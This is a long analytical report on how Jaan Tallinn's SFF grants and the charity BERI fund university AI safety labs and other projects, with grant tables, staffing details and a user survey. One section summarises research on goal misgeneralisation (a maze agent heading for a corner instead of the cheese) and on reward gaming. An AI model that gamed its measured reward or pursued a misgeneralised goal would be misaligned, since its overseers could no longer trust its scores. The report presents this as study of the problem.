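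The papers do not identify the people on BERI's payroll. Six of the Profile's eight authors give CLTC's AI Security Initiative as their affiliation. The other two were Brandie Nonnecke, at Berkeley's CITRIS Policy Lab and public policy school, and Dan Hendrycks, at the Berkeley AI Research Lab. BERI's staff can have a Berkeley affiliation without being Berkeley employees, so an affiliation shows where someone did the work but not who employed them.

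Their titles suggest who employed them. Newman and Nonnecke directed Berkeley programmes, so the university probably employed them. In 2023 Evan Murphy and Krystal Jackson were non-resident research fellows. Anthony Barrett, the lead author, was a visiting scholar who lived in Washington, according to Tech Policy Press' *Anthony M. Barrett*. Universities often give such titles to people paid by someone else, so these three are the most likely to have worked for BERI. The other two CLTC authors, Nada Madkour and Deepika Raman, could have worked for either the university or BERI.

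Barrett was already well into his career. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Tony Barrett Moves to Senior Advisor* records that he co-founded the small research non-profit in 2011 and later joined the US government's cybersecurity agency. An academic job at Berkeley would have had fewer advantages for him than for a new postdoctoral researcher. He could write standards without a laboratory or doctoral students, and working from Washington put him close to the government officials he wanted to persuade.

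Working through BERI suited work of this kind because Berkeley did not have to create a post on the other side of the country. CLTC hosted the work and put Berkeley's name on the cover, which probably made NIST and the companies more willing to read it.

### Living on annual grants

Tallinn's support fell sharply, which is the weakness of the arrangement. The table shows how much research time each grant could buy, assuming a full-time researcher costs BERI $130,000 a year, including benefits and payroll taxes.

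| Round | Recommended for BERI-CLTC | Time for one researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, first half | $522,000 | 4 years |
| 2025 | $141,000 | 13 months |
| 2026 | $57,000 | 5 months |

SFF listed no grants for the collaboration in the second half of 2023 or in 2024. This gap may not have caused a crisis, because $522,000 would have paid two researchers for two years. The 2026 grant, however, was 89 per cent smaller than the first and would not have covered the full year of work that BERI once said it needed to guarantee its contractors.

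SFF was not short of money, since its 2026 Main Round was much larger than the 2025 round. The collaboration may have asked for less, because updating the Profile should cost less than writing it. Other donors may have taken over, or the collaboration may have lost its supporters among SFF's evaluators. SFF attributes the entire $141,000 in 2025 to the three Recommenders on the Fairness Track. One of them, Irene Solaiman, had commented on the team's work and knew it well enough to judge it. The evaluators change regularly, and in 2026 SFF gave its specialised tracks new themes.

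For a researcher whose salary depends on these grants, the reason for a cut matters less than the timing. Someone with five months of funding left has to find another donor, work part-time or look for another job. A university can sometimes move a researcher to another project or cover a gap from its own funds. BERI could do the same only if it had money that donors had not reserved for other groups.

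This uncertainty hurts standards work more than most. The writers need to know the officials and follow a draft through several rounds of comments, and a replacement can't quickly build those relationships. NIST took 18 months to go from the first version of its framework to its generative AI profile. A researcher hired with the 2025 grant alone would have run out of money before a process that long ended.

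## Faculty labs paid directly, from Krueger's group to the 2026 round

For most of the newer faculty labs on its list, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended paying the university directly. A professor with an established post needs an intermediary less than a visiting scholar on annual grants does, because the university already has a payroll for the professor's students and postdocs and can receive the gift itself. The first large grant was $1 million in 2021 for David Krueger's AI safety group at Cambridge. No later SFF round has recommended more to a university for a single group.

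### A million dollars for a new lecturer

Krueger joined Cambridge as an assistant professor in 2021, after training in deep learning in Montreal. British universities normally pay new lecturers a salary but expect them to raise the money for their own teams. In the first half of 2021, SFF recommended that Tallinn give the $1 million to Cambridge in America. It was the fourth-largest recommendation in the round, and about $100,000 more than Tallinn's gift for Andrew Critch's work at Berkeley.

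*David Krueger*, a grant summary on the ARM Fund's website, describes a separate award of $200,000 in February 2021 for start-up computing. The group had fewer than two GPUs (the chips used to train AI models) per member, and none were state of the art. The award would have bought roughly one of the eight-GPU machines that Nvidia had launched the year before at $199,000. Because this award paid for computing, more of Tallinn's money could go to people.

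There is no public breakdown of how Krueger spent the $1 million. The table shows one plausible three-year budget, based on assumed annual costs of about $57,000 for a postdoc and about $60,000, including fees, for a doctoral student from overseas.

| Item | Cost over three years |
|---|---|
| Two postdocs | $342,000 |
| Three doctoral students | $540,000 |
| Computing, travel and visitors | $118,000 |

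Five researchers would be a good-sized group for someone in a first faculty post. British students pay lower fees, so Krueger could have supported more of them with the same money.

He also had unusual freedom in choosing what they worked on, because a gift for general support let him hire people first and decide on the projects with them. A government research council normally wants a defined project, which it compares with proposals from the rest of the discipline. Krueger's profile at the Computational and Biological Learning Lab, in Cambridge's engineering department, lists an interest in "speculative concerns" about more advanced AI. A panel of computer scientists in 2021 could easily have marked that down.

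### What the group worked on

Much of the group's research concerned AI systems that learn the wrong lesson from apparently successful training. *What is David Krueger working on?*, a short online explainer, describes an experiment on this problem, called goal misgeneralisation. Krueger and his co-authors trained a simulated agent to find cheese in a maze, but during training the cheese was always in the top right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to that corner. It had learned to navigate well, but towards the corner instead of the cheese. A more capable system with this flaw could be worse than an incompetent one, because it would pursue the wrong aim skilfully.

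Tallinn's gift probably contributed little to that experiment, because the first version of the paper appeared in May 2021. But the group kept working on the problem. The ERA Fellowship, a research training programme, lists on its *Our Fellows* page a master's student who interned at the Krueger AI Safety Lab and had a project on preventing goal misgeneralisation by choosing training examples according to "regret", the difference between the best possible score and the score the agent gets.

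Suppose reaching the cheese is worth one point. An agent that always goes to the top right corner scores one when the cheese is there, so its regret is zero. When the cheese is in the bottom left, the agent scores zero and its regret is one. A program that looks for mazes with high regret will produce more mazes like the second, so the agent can no longer do well by heading for the top right. The method depends on someone scoring the agent correctly in the new mazes, which is much harder for tasks where people disagree about what counts as success.

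In 2022 Krueger and three co-authors published a theoretical result on reward gaming, where a system raises its measured score in ways that defeat the purpose of the measure. They called a measure unhackable if improving the measured score can never make the true result worse. They proved that if a system can choose from every possible way of behaving, including random mixtures, an unhackable measure must rank all of them exactly as the true goal does, so a nearly correct measure offers no guarantee. The only exceptions are trivial cases in which the measure or the goal treats all behaviour as equally good.

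These are useful contributions to the field, but the gift didn't pay for everyone connected with the lab. For example, ERA Fellowship's *2024 Mentors* lists Fazl Barez as an affiliate while he was a research fellow at Oxford. Counting every affiliate and paper would exaggerate what Tallinn's money achieved.

Krueger, whose lab the gift supported, also tried to reduce AI risk in other ways. In a profile for the Future of Life Institute, *David Krueger*, he wrote that technical research "may play an important role, but is unlikely to play a decisive one". He also served as a research director at the British government's AI Security Institute, according to *David Krueger*, from the Canadian research organisation CIFAR. He took up that role in 2023, and the University of Cambridge's *How can AI safety research reduce the risks of AI?* (2023) shows that he was still leading his group that November.

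### When the professor moves

Krueger left Cambridge in 2024 to become an assistant professor at the Université de Montréal and a member of Mila, the city's AI research institute, but kept an affiliation with CSER in Cambridge. He has held a Canada CIFAR AI Chair at Mila since 2025, as announced in Mila's *Professor David Scott Krueger Appointed Canada CIFAR AI Chair*. Schmidt Sciences' *David Krueger* lists him in that funder's programme on trustworthy AI.

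It isn't public how much of Tallinn's gift was left when Krueger moved, or what happened to it. A gift to a university normally stays there when a professor leaves. Cambridge could have spent the remainder on students finishing their doctorates, or agreed to send it to Montreal. Very little may have been left, because on the three-year budget above the money would have run out at about the time he moved.

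It is also unclear what happened to the group. Krueger could have continued to supervise Cambridge students from Montreal, but a postdoc employed by Cambridge could not simply have taken the contract to Canada. This is a weakness of paying a university to support a group that depends on one person. Money held by BERI might have been easier to move with him, if BERI had been willing to work with him in Montreal.

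### Fifteen smaller grants

SFF's later recommendations for faculty labs were smaller. The table also includes $11,000 for a Carnegie Mellon lab, from the same round as Krueger's grant. It leaves out a 2024 round on hardware for governing AI, in which other donors funded the university grants.

| Round | Group | Amount from Tallinn | Receiving charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, first half | Laboratory for Social Minds | $11,000 | Carnegie Mellon University |
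| 2022, first half | Laboratory for Social Minds | $244,000 | Carnegie Mellon University |
| 2022, second half | University of Wisconsin–Madison | $309,000 | University of Wisconsin Foundation |
| 2023, first half | Roman Yampolskiy's group | $274,000 | University of Louisville Foundation |
| 2023, second half | Max Tegmark's group | $223,000 | Massachusetts Institute of Technology |
| 2023, second half | Australian Responsible Autonomous Agents Group | $83,000 | Federation University Australia |
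| 2024 | AI Governance Lab | $326,000 | Brown University |
| 2024 | Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory lab | $480,000 | Australian National University |
| 2024 | Machine Learning for Socio-technical Systems Lab | $163,000 | University of Rhode Island Foundation & Alumni Engagement |
| 2024 | Emma Pierson's work | $365,000 | Regents of the University of California at Berkeley |
| 2025 | Angelina Wang's Responsible AI Lab | $170,000 | Cornell University |
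| 2025 | Toronto and Michigan NLP Group for AI Safety | $50,000, plus a $51,000 matching pledge | University of Toronto and University of Michigan, half each |
| 2025 | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | $311,000 | University of Oxford Development Trust Fund |
| 2026 | LIL Lab | $433,000 | Cornell University |
| 2026 | Civic Machines Lab | $170,000 | Technical University of Munich |

Dustin Moskovitz was to add $27,000 for the LIL Lab. Excluding that and the matching pledge, the fifteen grants total $3.61 million, with a median of $244,000, about a quarter of what SFF recommended for Krueger.

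Only the Laboratory for Social Minds appears twice, since Cornell's two grants were for different labs, so a professor could not safely rely on a second grant. An American doctorate usually takes five years or more, and admitting several students on one award would be risky. The money is better suited to a postdoc on a short contract, or to keeping a student or project going until a larger grant arrives.

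SFF lists the purpose of all fifteen grants as general support, and some entries contain little else. The Wisconsin entry doesn't name a professor or a lab, so readers can't tell what research the $309,000 was for. In its 2025 announcement, SFF assigned the Toronto group's entire grant to Toronto, but its current list splits the money equally between Toronto and Michigan. Each university will receive only $25,000 unless other donors give enough to release the matching pledge.

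SFF also recommended grants for university projects that don't fit in a table of AI labs. In 2023, for example, it recommended $700,000 for a team in George Church's lab that studies meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm. One of the smaller AI projects in 2026 was at Stanford and focused on Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check mathematical proofs. The project was to receive $35,000 and a $40,000 matching pledge.

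### How the Fairness Track changed the list

Some earlier recipients were already well known for their work on existential risk. Yampolskiy had argued for years that people may be unable to control superhuman AI, and Tegmark had co-founded the Future of Life Institute with Tallinn. In 2024 the list began to include more labs that study discrimination, unequal access to technology and the social effects of AI.

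The Fairness Track, new in 2024, had an expected budget of $1–3 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* (2024) called for work on giving the "global majority" more say over AI, on monopolies in AI development, and on abuses of power that arise from unfair discrimination. SFF also wanted a wider range of people to share in governing AI and benefiting from it.

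SFF said it appointed separate evaluators because people on the left and right tend to champion different values, so a panel that looks for consensus may neglect values that would benefit everyone. SFF's *Freedom and Fairness Tracks* defines a fair society as one where "morally arbitrary facts don't avoidably determine people's life chances". It also argues that fairness is a step towards reducing larger risks, because the importance people give to it will affect how companies and governments develop AI.

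The new track made a great difference to universities. This breakdown of the 2024 round counts only money payable directly to a university or its fundraising charity:

| Evaluators | Total recommended | Payable to universities | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | $11.78 million | $4,000 | less than 0.1% |
| Freedom Track | $3.29 million | $0 | 0% |
| Fairness Track | $2.26 million | $1.13 million | 50% |
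| Synthetic mean | $1.69 million | $94,000 | 6% |

The Fairness Track's university money includes the $233,000 for Cambridge's AI: Futures and Responsibility Programme and $38,000 for Vanderbilt. Its three Recommenders accounted for 92 per cent of the money the round recommended directly to universities. The Main Track's six Recommenders might have given more if they had not expected the Fairness Track to support these labs. Even so, $4,000 out of almost $12 million suggests that faculty labs were a low priority for them.

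The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists no Speculation Grant for Brown, Rhode Island, Pierson or Vanderbilt, although applicants normally needed one to be sure of an evaluation. Nine recipients in the round had none, and eight of them got all or most of their money through the Fairness Track. Those eight accounted for 83 per cent of what the track recommended. SFF allowed Recommenders to invite applications and to consider applicants without a Speculation Grant, so the Fairness Track's Recommenders very likely invited some of these labs to apply.

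Some of the Fairness Track's $1.13 million for universities went to recipients who were not newcomers. The Cambridge programme grew out of CSER, and CHAI lists Pierson as an affiliate, although she may have joined after SFF recommended her grant. Cambridge and Pierson together account for just over half of the money. Brown, Rhode Island and Vanderbilt account for nearly all the rest, and are better examples of how the track reached beyond the usual recipients.

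The effect was weaker in 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund attributes all of Wang's $170,000 to the Fairness Track, along with about half of the Oxford Martin initiative's grant and $17,000 of the Toronto group's. That comes to $341,000, or 19 per cent of the $1.8 million the track recommended. The track's largest recommendation was $318,000 for GovAI, which had received money in several earlier rounds. All three university groups also had Speculation Grants this time, so they had entered by the normal route.

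Whether these labs were a good use of Tallinn's money depends on what the money was for. A lab that makes a medical algorithm fairer may do a lot of good without making a catastrophe less likely, and it can apply to public health funders that would never support research on human extinction. SFF would reply that powerful AI is more dangerous in a society where a few people control it and others have no say. That argument is stronger for the lab at Brown, which works on AI governance, than for medical research. Tallinn's interest in fairness also went beyond the Fairness Track. In 2024 SFF's Initiative Committee recommended $75,000 from him for ACM FAccT, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency.

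### Two labs from the 2024 round

Emma Pierson is a computer scientist at Berkeley who uses data to study inequality and health. In 2021 she and four co-authors investigated why Black patients with knee arthritis often report more pain than white patients whose X-rays look equally bad. They trained a model to predict a patient's pain from the X-ray, rather than to copy a radiologist's grade. The standard grades explained 9 per cent of the racial difference in pain, and the model's predictions explained 43 per cent. The X-rays contained signs of painful damage that the usual scale missed. This could affect treatment, because doctors use the grades to help decide who should have surgery.

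That study came three years before SFF's recommendation, so the grant did not contribute to it, but it is evidence of the kind of work the evaluators were backing. The $365,000 came at a useful time, because Pierson was about to recruit doctoral students to start at Berkeley in autumn 2025. If a student costs $90,000 a year in pay, fees and benefits, the grant would support one for about four years.

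In 2025 she and four co-authors published a method for finding patterns in large collections of text, such as what makes people click on a headline, and turning them into testable hypotheses. It uses sparse autoencoders, which AI safety researchers also use to study how language models work internally. The first version appeared only a few months after the 2024 round, so the grant probably paid for little of the work. The grant's results are more likely to come from the students who started in 2025, and it is too early to judge their work.

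The Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory lab at the Australian National University is closer to philosophy. Its founder, Seth Lazar, studies the moral and political questions that AI raises, including who should have power over it. In 2023 he and Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, argued in the journal *Science* that technical work alone cannot make AI safe, and that people beyond a narrow group of specialists should help decide what safety means.

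The lab's Speculation Grant was fifteen times what the round's evaluators later recommended. Most of their recommended amount came from the synthetic mean, with only $8,000 from the Fairness Track. Speculators had about $500,000 each on average in early 2025, so one may have spent nearly a whole budget on this lab, or several may have contributed. The lab's funding is among the largest in the table because of those early decisions.

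In 2025 Lazar and his colleagues tested whether language models could recognise the morally important details of a situation. The models generally did better than non-expert people on short, tidy dilemmas, but several did worse than people when the researchers hid the important facts among irrelevant ones. A company that tests its models only on tidy examples could therefore overestimate their judgement, which matters for safety as well as ethics. The work came after the grant and is the kind of research the grant was meant to support, but the grant may not have paid for it.

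### Four million dollars for Mila

In 2024, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's Initiative Committee recommended $4 million for Mila, more than all fifteen grants in the table combined. The money was for Safe AI for Humanity, a project led by Yoshua Bengio, Mila's founder and a Turing Award winner. The committee takes no applications, so Bengio did not have to compete with other applicants in a round.

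SFF's entries for the fifteen lab grants don't mention overhead, so each professor has to settle it with the university. The entry for Mila allows overhead but sets no percentage. If Mila used a tenth of its grant for overhead, that would be $400,000, which is larger than all but two of the grants in the table.

Four million dollars would have paid for about 16 grants of the median size, $244,000. The argument for giving it to Bengio is that he could recruit a strong team at once and keep it together for several years, which is difficult on one such grant. His reputation could also persuade other scientists to take the risks of AI seriously. The argument for many smaller grants, which was also the argument for Krueger's computing award, is that each new lab trains more researchers and offers another chance of a useful discovery. If Bengio's approach is wrong, 16 labs with different ideas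 are more likely to find a better one than a large team working on his.

In February 2025, Bengio and his co-authors proposed a "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict events without pursuing goals of its own. They suggested that people could use it for research and to check whether another AI's planned action was likely to cause harm. The main difficulty is that companies earn money from systems that act for their customers, so a safe system that only answers questions may not stop them from building riskier ones. Using it to check those systems would help only if the companies agreed or governments required it.

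In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a separate non-profit, to continue this work. Mila had supported it in its early stages, and Tallinn was one of its first donors. It isn't public how much of the $4 million Mila had spent by then, or whether any of it went to LawZero.

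## BERI's programme for small university groups

Even when a university can accept a gift for a professor's lab, hiring a part-time assistant or booking a visitor's flights through it can be slow. BERI runs a programme for academics with small needs like these, and they can apply without first finding a donor. By January 2024, BERI was working with 37 university groups, fewer than ten of which had appeared on SFF's list. BERI has since grown much larger, but most of the money SFF now recommends through it is for projects outside universities or only loosely tied to them.

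### How a group joins

BERI has found many of its groups through open calls on the EA Forum. It posted calls in April 2021, in 2022 and in July 2023. Individual academics could apply as well as research groups. In 2021 BERI asked for people working on "long-termist" projects, which aim to improve the distant future. In 2023 it asked for research that fitted its own mission, to improve civilisation's long-term prospects for survival and flourishing. Within that broad mission, BERI currently concentrates on existential risk and AI safety.

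The 2023 call was for "trial" collaborators, but it set no length for the trial and no standard for passing it. A trial makes sense for both sides, because BERI learns what the group needs and the group learns whether BERI is quicker than its university. BERI had planned a similar trial period for CHAI's contractors.

The help BERI offers is free to the group. Its examples have hardly changed since 2021:

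- equipment, software and food
- an Uber account, so that visitors and staff can travel without paying first and claiming the money back
- experts hired to support the research

University groups send their requests to BERI's small core staff, not to a committee of academics. Elizabeth Cooper, then BERI's deputy director, described the job in *BERI is Hiring* (2024). She held regular calls with the groups, ran their hiring rounds, bought what they needed, processed payments and reimbursements, and approved credit card spending. About half of BERI's work was unplanned, and much of that was responding to new requests.

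A current example is the Safe Robotics Laboratory at Princeton, led by Jaime Fernández Fisac. In April 2026 BERI advertised for an assistant to help the lab with research operations, publications and outreach. The assistant would work remotely for ten hours a week at $35–50 an hour for an initial six months, a total of $9,100 to $13,000 before payroll costs. A university could create such a post, but it might take nearly as much paperwork as a full-time job. BERI expected to extend the contract if fundraising succeeded, so a group already in the programme can still lose its help if the money runs out.

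The programme therefore needs donors who will fund groups before BERI chooses them. Open Philanthropy gave BERI $70,000 to expand its 2024 intake, in a grant that the Longterm Wiki dates to October 2023. Split evenly among ten groups, the grant would have given each $7,000, enough for about 165 hours of help at the middle of the Princeton pay range. SFF has also recommended general support for BERI in four rounds, starting with $247,000 from Tallinn in 2020. BERI can use this money for its own staff or for groups that have no grant in their name.

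### From 14 groups to more than 150

BERI's published counts show rapid growth, but they don't all count the same thing:

| Date | Number | What BERI counted |
|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | 14 | University collaborations |
| July 2022 | 22 | Research groups |
| January 2024 | 37 | University groups |
| April 2026 | over 115 | Active collaborations, in 15 countries |
| 2026 | over 150 | Groups and projects supported |

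The rise to 37 is the easiest to interpret, because those were all university groups. BERI reported in its January 2024 post that it had taken on twice as many new collaborators in 2023 as in any earlier year. The open call that summer and the arrival of a second core employee probably helped.

The figure of more than 150 comes from BERI's home page. It probably includes groups BERI no longer supports, which would explain why it is higher than the 115 active collaborations. It also includes projects outside universities. The number of university groups must therefore have grown by less than the fourfold increase from 37 to 150.

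BERI's spending has also grown. In its 2021 call, BERI reported over $2 million in support for university groups since 2017. That figure rose to over $4 million in 2022 and $6 million in the July 2023 call. By 2026, BERI's home page gave a total of more than $33 million in programme spending. That total covers all of BERI's programmes, including the grants it once made with Tallinn's money, so it isn't comparable with the earlier figures for university groups.

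BERI says it "exceeded $8.26M in grants" in 2025, but does not specify whether it received this money or paid it out. Either way, the total is more than all the support it had given university groups in its first six years.

### Three small accounts

Three entries on SFF's list come closest to the kind of group the open calls were meant to reach. Tallinn was the only funder of all three. The table shows how long each grant could pay for either a full-time researcher or an assistant. The researcher is assumed to cost $130,000 a year, as earlier for CLTC, and the assistant $42.50 an hour before payroll costs, as on the Princeton terms.

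| Account | Round | Amount | Full-time researcher | Assistant, ten hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERI-ALL | 2022, second half | $150,000 | 14 months | 6 years 9 months |
| BERI-SRL | 2023, second half | $52,000 | 5 months | 2 years 4 months |
| BERI-DMIP | 2024 | $66,000 | 6 months | 3 years |

ALL is probably the Autonomous Learning Laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, since BERI's blog has linked to its website. The laboratory studies reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. SRL is very likely the Safe Robotics Laboratory at Princeton, since the initials match and BERI was still hiring for that lab in 2026. It is unclear which group DMIP refers to.

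The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists each grant's purpose as general support of the collaboration, so there is no public record of what the money bought. None of the grants was large enough to fund a doctoral student for five years at American rates, and only the $150,000 for ALL would have covered a full-time researcher for a year. The amounts were well suited to part-time help, equipment and travel.

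What a lab wants to buy is a better explanation than the small amounts for why the money went through BERI. A university account is adequate for a student's summer salary or a conference fee, while BERI is more useful for a contractor in another country or a job of ten hours a week. SFF has also recommended small grants directly to universities, with $11,000 for Carnegie Mellon in 2021 and $5,000 for Vanderbilt in 2026.

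SFF has not recommended a second grant for any of the three collaborations. If SRL is the Princeton lab, however, BERI was still recruiting for it more than two years after the first grant. Other donors may have contributed, or the lab may have spent its $52,000 slowly.

A lab can leave a small BERI account unused for months and then draw on it when something urgent comes up. This is an advantage over some university grants, which have an end date after which the professor must return unspent money or ask for an extension.

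### Why Chicago's laboratory is a useful comparison

The Existential Risk Laboratory (XLab) at the University of Chicago studies threats to human civilisation. In the first half of 2023, SFF recommended $380,000 from Tallinn for XLab, payable to the university. In 2026 it recommended $19,000 from Tallinn and $310,000 from Moskovitz, this time payable to BERI.

Several other groups have received money by both routes, but often for different purposes. At CHAI, for example, one gift to Berkeley supported a particular scientist, and the later grants to BERI supported a collaboration. Both recommendations for XLab were for general support, and the second was only 13 per cent smaller than the first, so the change of route is harder to explain by a change in what the funders wanted to support.

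SFF gives no reason for the change. Neither funder seems to have required it, because in the same round SFF recommended money from both men for Cornell's LIL Lab and for a mathematics conference, with universities as the receiving charities. More likely, XLab or the University of Chicago asked for the money to go through BERI. XLab may have found the university slow to hire or buy things with the first grant, or the university may have taken more for overhead than XLab expected. Or nothing may have gone wrong with the first grant, and XLab's plans for 2026 may have involved more people from outside Chicago.

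Suppose XLab used the 2023 grant to employ a programme manager at the university and wanted to keep that person in 2026. It would have three options:

1. BERI could give some of the money to the university, which would go on paying the salary. The university might then deduct overhead, and the laboratory would lose much of the benefit of using BERI.
2. BERI could employ the manager directly. The manager would leave the university's payroll and perhaps lose its pension, health insurance or tuition benefits.
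3. XLab could pay the manager from another university account and use BERI's money for other expenses.

The third option is the simplest, but it needs a second source of money. BERI would be easier to use for a summer programme with students from several universities, because it could pay all of them on the same terms.

The two grants aren't enough to tell which route gave XLab more research for the money. That would require knowing how much of each grant reached the laboratory, how long hiring took, and what the people hired achieved. But the change of route suggests that BERI can attract a group even when the group's university has already shown that it can accept Tallinn's money.

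Tallinn's own support for XLab fell by 95 per cent between the two grants. Without a second funder, the laboratory would have had only his $19,000 in 2026, enough to pay a full-time researcher for less than two months.

### Projects that live at BERI

BERI also acts as a fiscal sponsor for projects that have no host institution, as it did for MATS until 2024. The university labs it works with are legally part of their universities, which pay the professors and usually most of the staff.

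The largest of BERI's current projects on SFF's list is the Oxford China Policy Lab, whose researchers work on China and technology:

| Round | From Tallinn | From other funders | Matching pledge from Tallinn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, second half | $10,000 | – | – |
| 2023, second half | $1,000 | $252,000 (Future of Life Institute) | – |
| 2024 | $219,000 | – | – |
| 2025 | $480,000 | – | $239,000 |
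| 2026 | $149,000 | $1,246,000 (Moskovitz) | $206,000 |

Excluding the matching pledges, these recommendations total $2.36 million, almost twice what SFF has recommended for CHAI through BERI. None of this money was payable to the University of Oxford, although the policy lab has Oxford in its name. In 2025, however, SFF recommended money for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative through Oxford's own fundraising trust, so a group within the university can receive a grant that way.

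The ILINA Program, which trains African researchers, is also on the list. Tallinn was to give it $369,000 in 2025 and $121,000 in 2026, plus a matching pledge of $459,000. Almost four-fifths of the 2026 offer depends on outside donations. BERI signs the project's contracts, so if it hires people in the hope of a full match and the donations don't come, it has to find more money or end the contracts.

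Two other projects appeared for the first time in 2026. SFF recommended $378,000 for GreenEarth and $186,000 for the Conflict Superintelligence Institute, as well as smaller matching pledges for both.

The following table divides everything SFF has recommended through BERI into three groups. It includes all funders and leaves out matching pledges.

| Year | University groups | Other projects | BERI itself |
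|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $20,000 | – | $247,000 |
| 2021 | $1,647,000 | – | – |
| 2022 | $318,000 | $10,000 | – |
| 2023 | $1,205,000 | $695,000 | $60,000 |
| 2024 | $66,000 | $219,000 | $126,000 |
| 2025 | $141,000 | $849,000 | – |
| 2026 | $386,000 | $2,080,000 | $549,000 |

Until mid-2023, university groups received nearly all the money that SFF recommended through BERI for particular projects. In 2026 they received 13 per cent of the total, and other projects received 69 per cent.

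The table counts MATS and the Oxford China Policy Lab as other projects. Counting the policy lab as a university group would substantially raise the groups' share of the 2026 money, to 59 per cent. Even then, BERI would be doing a different job from the one it did for CHAI. A lab that needs $1.4 million in a year probably depends on BERI for salaries, while a professor with a small account wants help the university can't easily provide.

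SFF's recommendations are also only part of BERI's income. The 2025 recommendations totalled $990,000, excluding matching pledges, compared with BERI's $8.26 million in grants that year. Other donors may have given more to university groups. But BERI's description of its work is consistent with SFF's list. In January 2024 it called collaboration with university groups its "main focus", while its home page now presents university collaborations and sponsored projects side by side.

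### A small staff with more to do

For several years Sawyer Bernath was BERI's only core employee. The other employees worked within particular research groups and had no part in running the charity. In July 2022 BERI advertised for a deputy director, the first core post it had tried to fill since hiring Bernath three years before. Cooper took the job in 2023 and had become executive director by 2026.

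Cooper was also a visiting researcher at CSER from March 2024 to February 2025, while she was BERI's deputy director, according to CSER's *Elizabeth Cooper*. She was to help CSER's managers with fundraising and bringing people into the field. This work would have taught her a good deal about what a university centre needs from an outside charity.

BERI advertised the deputy's post again in October 2024 and then in April 2026, its third attempt to fill it in less than four years. It now wants a successor as well as an assistant, and expects the new deputy to be able to run the organisation within one or two years. The salary is $110,000–$150,000. The job combines finance, personnel, legal work, fiscal sponsorship and support for researchers, which BERI compares to five or six jobs at a larger organisation. Because so much depends on one or two people, a resignation could delay payments to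 dozens of groups.

The time available for each group has probably fallen. Cooper spent 35 per cent of her time directly supporting university collaborations in the year to October 2024. That is 14 hours of a 40-hour week, or about 23 minutes a week for each of the 37 groups BERI had reported that January. BERI expects the new deputy to spend the same share of the week on collaborations of all kinds, which is about seven minutes a week for each of the 115 collaborations.

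This is a crude measure, because many groups need nothing in a given week and a large project may have its own operations staff. The executive director and other employees can help too. But BERI has shown signs of strain. In January 2024 it published its goals for the year to make itself more accountable. "Coming Up for Air", published in 2026, was its first blog post in nearly two years.

A small lab risks having its requests wait behind more urgent work. A professor can manage for another week without a software licence, but a sponsored project's staff must be paid on time, and its accounts, contracts and tax filings have deadlines too. It would make sense for BERI to deal with these first, even if it valued the small lab's research just as highly.

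Hosting larger projects also benefits university groups. BERI now handles employment in several countries, sometimes through an employer of record, a company that legally employs someone abroad on another organisation's behalf. This could solve the problem FHI would have faced in 2021 if it had wanted BERI to employ an assistant in Britain. BERI would find it hard to justify learning how to do this for one ten-hour job, but a small lab can use an arrangement BERI has already made for a larger project.

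BERI can also pay for part of its core staff by charging sponsored projects for its work. That income may not last, since a successful project can leave, as MATS did when it set up its own charity. BERI would then need fewer staff, but it would also have less income to cover its fixed costs.

BERI planned to hire several more people within a year of its latest job advertisement. The $549,000 in general support that SFF recommended in 2026 could pay three of them for a year, assuming each earned the midpoint of the deputy director's salary range and benefits and payroll taxes added 25%. Small labs would benefit most if at least one of the new employees worked mainly on their requests.

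## What BERI's service saved and what it cost

BERI saves researchers time, but it saves less money than a university's overhead rate might suggest. University groups get its help free, so there is no price to show how much they value it. The best evidence is a January 2022 survey in which BERI asked people it had helped what would have happened without its help.

### What the researchers said

BERI sent the survey to 58 people, including at least one from each of its 14 university collaborations at the time. It had helped 47 of them in 2021, and it added others who had worked closely with it in earlier years. Twenty-eight people replied, all anonymously. Their average estimates were:

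| What would have happened to the projects BERI helped | Share of projects |
|---|---|
| They would probably not have happened without BERI | 35% |
| They would have happened, but more slowly or with more of the researcher's time | 54% |
| BERI made them slower or more difficult | 1% |

The first two figures leave about 11 per cent of projects that would have gone just as well without BERI. The 1 per cent comes from a single respondent, who put the share at 20 per cent. The other 22 people who answered that question put it at zero.

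A hiring delay that would only be a nuisance for a three-year post can easily cancel a short job. Sawyer Bernath, who ran BERI at the time, mentions hiring a research assistant for a month at two days' notice in *Should there be a BERI for animal welfare or global poverty?* (posted as sawyer, 2022). Suppose a researcher has five weeks until a conference deadline and wants an assistant for the last four. If the university needs six weeks to hire someone, the work never happens.

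The written comments were mostly positive. One person described BERI's help with processes that were "otherwise incredibly painful or impossible", and another doubted they could have set up an organisation without it. Several praised BERI's quick replies, and one was glad to spend very little time on administration.

BERI published four answers about what people disliked, and only two of them were complaints. One person thought BERI's advice was about 90 per cent good, but that they would sometimes have done better to follow their own intuition. Another had left an organisation, which made their group ineligible for BERI's support, and the group had to move its operations elsewhere. BERI removed the organisation's name, but it was probably a university, since BERI's collaborators worked at universities. If so, the group lost administrative support from both the university and BERI at about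 the same time. BERI now sponsors projects outside universities too, so a group in this position might be able to stay with BERI.

### Why the real effect was probably smaller

BERI chose whom to survey and favoured people it had helped recently or worked with closely, so someone who had tried BERI once and given up was less likely to be asked. Thirty of the 58 people surveyed did not reply. If all 30 believed that all their projects would have happened anyway, the average would fall from 35 per cent to 17 per cent. That would still be a substantial effect, if the 28 who replied guessed correctly.

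They also had a reason to answer generously, because they were getting a free service and wanted it to continue. Anonymity would have helped them be frank, but BERI was asking about its own work, and it later used the results to attract new users by directing applicants to them in its 2023 call for trial collaborators.

The averages count each person equally, however many projects they had. Suppose one researcher had two projects and thought neither would have happened without BERI, while another had 20 and thought the same of only two. Their answers of 100 per cent and 10 per cent average 55 per cent, but BERI made the difference to only four of the 22 projects, or 18 per cent. BERI acknowledged this problem in a footnote. The averages could also understate BERI's effect, if the heaviest users depended on it most.

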